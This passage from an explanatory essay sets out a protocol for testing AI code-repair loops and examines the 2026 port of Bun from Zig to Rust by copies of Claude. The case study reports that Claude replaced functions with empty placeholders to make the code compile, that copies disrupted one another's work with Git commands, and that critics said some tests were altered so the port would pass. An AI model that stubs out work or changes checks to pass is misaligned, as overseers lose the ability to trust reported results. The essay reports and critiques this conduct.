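5. Save every version of the work, with the checker's verdict, the cost and any human intervention.
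6. When a run ends, check the returned work once with the hidden check. To estimate the repair and damage probabilities, run the same check on the saved versions after all the runs are over.
7. Report four numbers: accepted and correct, accepted but incorrect, unfinished at the limit, and interrupted by an outside fault.
8. If anyone changes the loop after seeing the results, test it again on new tasks.

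The test must use runs of the real model, because the results of a simulation, such as the one behind the 4/δ bound, follow from the assumptions being tested.

The last step matters because repeated testing makes a false pass more likely. A loop that succeeds on exactly 90% of tasks passes the 29-task test about 5% of the time. If a developer tests five versions with that same success rate on separate sets of tasks and reports the best, the chance that at least one passes is 21%.

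Suppose a tester follows the protocol on 100 repair tasks with a limit of ten rounds. The checker accepts the work on 88 tasks, and the hidden check finds 83 of those correct. The other 12 runs are unfinished. A developer could truthfully say the loop "converged" on 88% of tasks, but it produced correct work within ten rounds on only 83%. At 95% confidence, the true share is at least about 76%, so the test doesn't support a claim that the loop gets at least 80% of tasks right.

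### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its developers originally wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of it from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

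The requirement was that Bun behave as it had before, and its existing test suite was the main checker. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. They first worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May, after the whole suite passed on all six platforms. The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

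This is strong evidence that such a loop can get a very large program to pass a demanding test suite. Outside evidence also shows that the result works in practice. In July, Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code.

The port passed the tests without fully meeting the requirement. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, faults that the old version didn't have, and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, the Zig code updated a list inside an assertion, a check that something is true. The Rust code looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of assertion from the version that users receive, so the update never happened. In another, a temporary value left in the code reduced the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000,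 which some real projects exceeded.

On one platform, the suite contained 60,624 tests. They were not a random sample of what users do, and the loop kept changing the code until they passed. The 3/*n* rule assumes random trials, so it can't be used here to claim a failure rate below 0.005%. The 19 regressions are a minimum, because they include only the faults someone has found.

Accounts differ on whether the tests stayed fixed. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted none of them. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report from May 2026, critics said the team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both could be true, and some changes may have been reasonable. For example, one test required an error on deeply nested input, but the Rust version used less memory and could process the input, so it failed the test. To settle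 the dispute, someone would have to compare every changed test with Bun's intended behaviour.

Sumner also intervened while the loop was running. Early on, copies of Claude disrupted one another's work with Git commands, and Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid those commands. When told to make the code compile, Claude replaced some functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner added a rule for the reviewers. The result therefore doesn't show what the loop would have done without an expert supervising and repairing it.

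The test results did not settle steadily either. Several earlier builds passed on all six platforms, but the four builds just before the merged one failed on all six. The code was still changing, so these failures may have come from new edits, flaky tests or both. Consecutive passes on unchanged code would have been better evidence that the work was finished.

Work continued long after the merge. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) found no stable release by 27 July. The number of open code changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, though some may be unrelated to the port. Lockwood suggests the total cost may be approaching $800,000, but this figure assumes spending of $10,000 a day and isn't based on accounts. In *Bun 1.4*, Bun's developers (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable Rust version on 20 August,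 14 weeks after the merge.

Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port, but nobody tested this, and nobody tried a different kind of loop with the same budget. A port makes a good hidden check possible because the old program can supply the expected results. The team could have held back some tests or generated new inputs, then compared the old and new programs on them before the merge. They would then have needed to sort any differences into new faults and old bugs that the port had fixed.

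The most important limit is that this is one project. One success in one attempt shows, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate for such ports is at least 5%. Even that assumes people would have counted a failure. Sumner began the port as a week-long trial that he didn't expect to work, and Techzine reports that on 5 May he suggested the code might never become part of Bun. If he had abandoned it, few people would have recorded it as a failed convergence test. Showing with the same confidence that at least 90% of such ports succeed would take 29 ports without a failure, or about $4.8 million if each cost as much as Bun's. Testing smaller programs would be cheaper, but the result would apply only to smaller programs.
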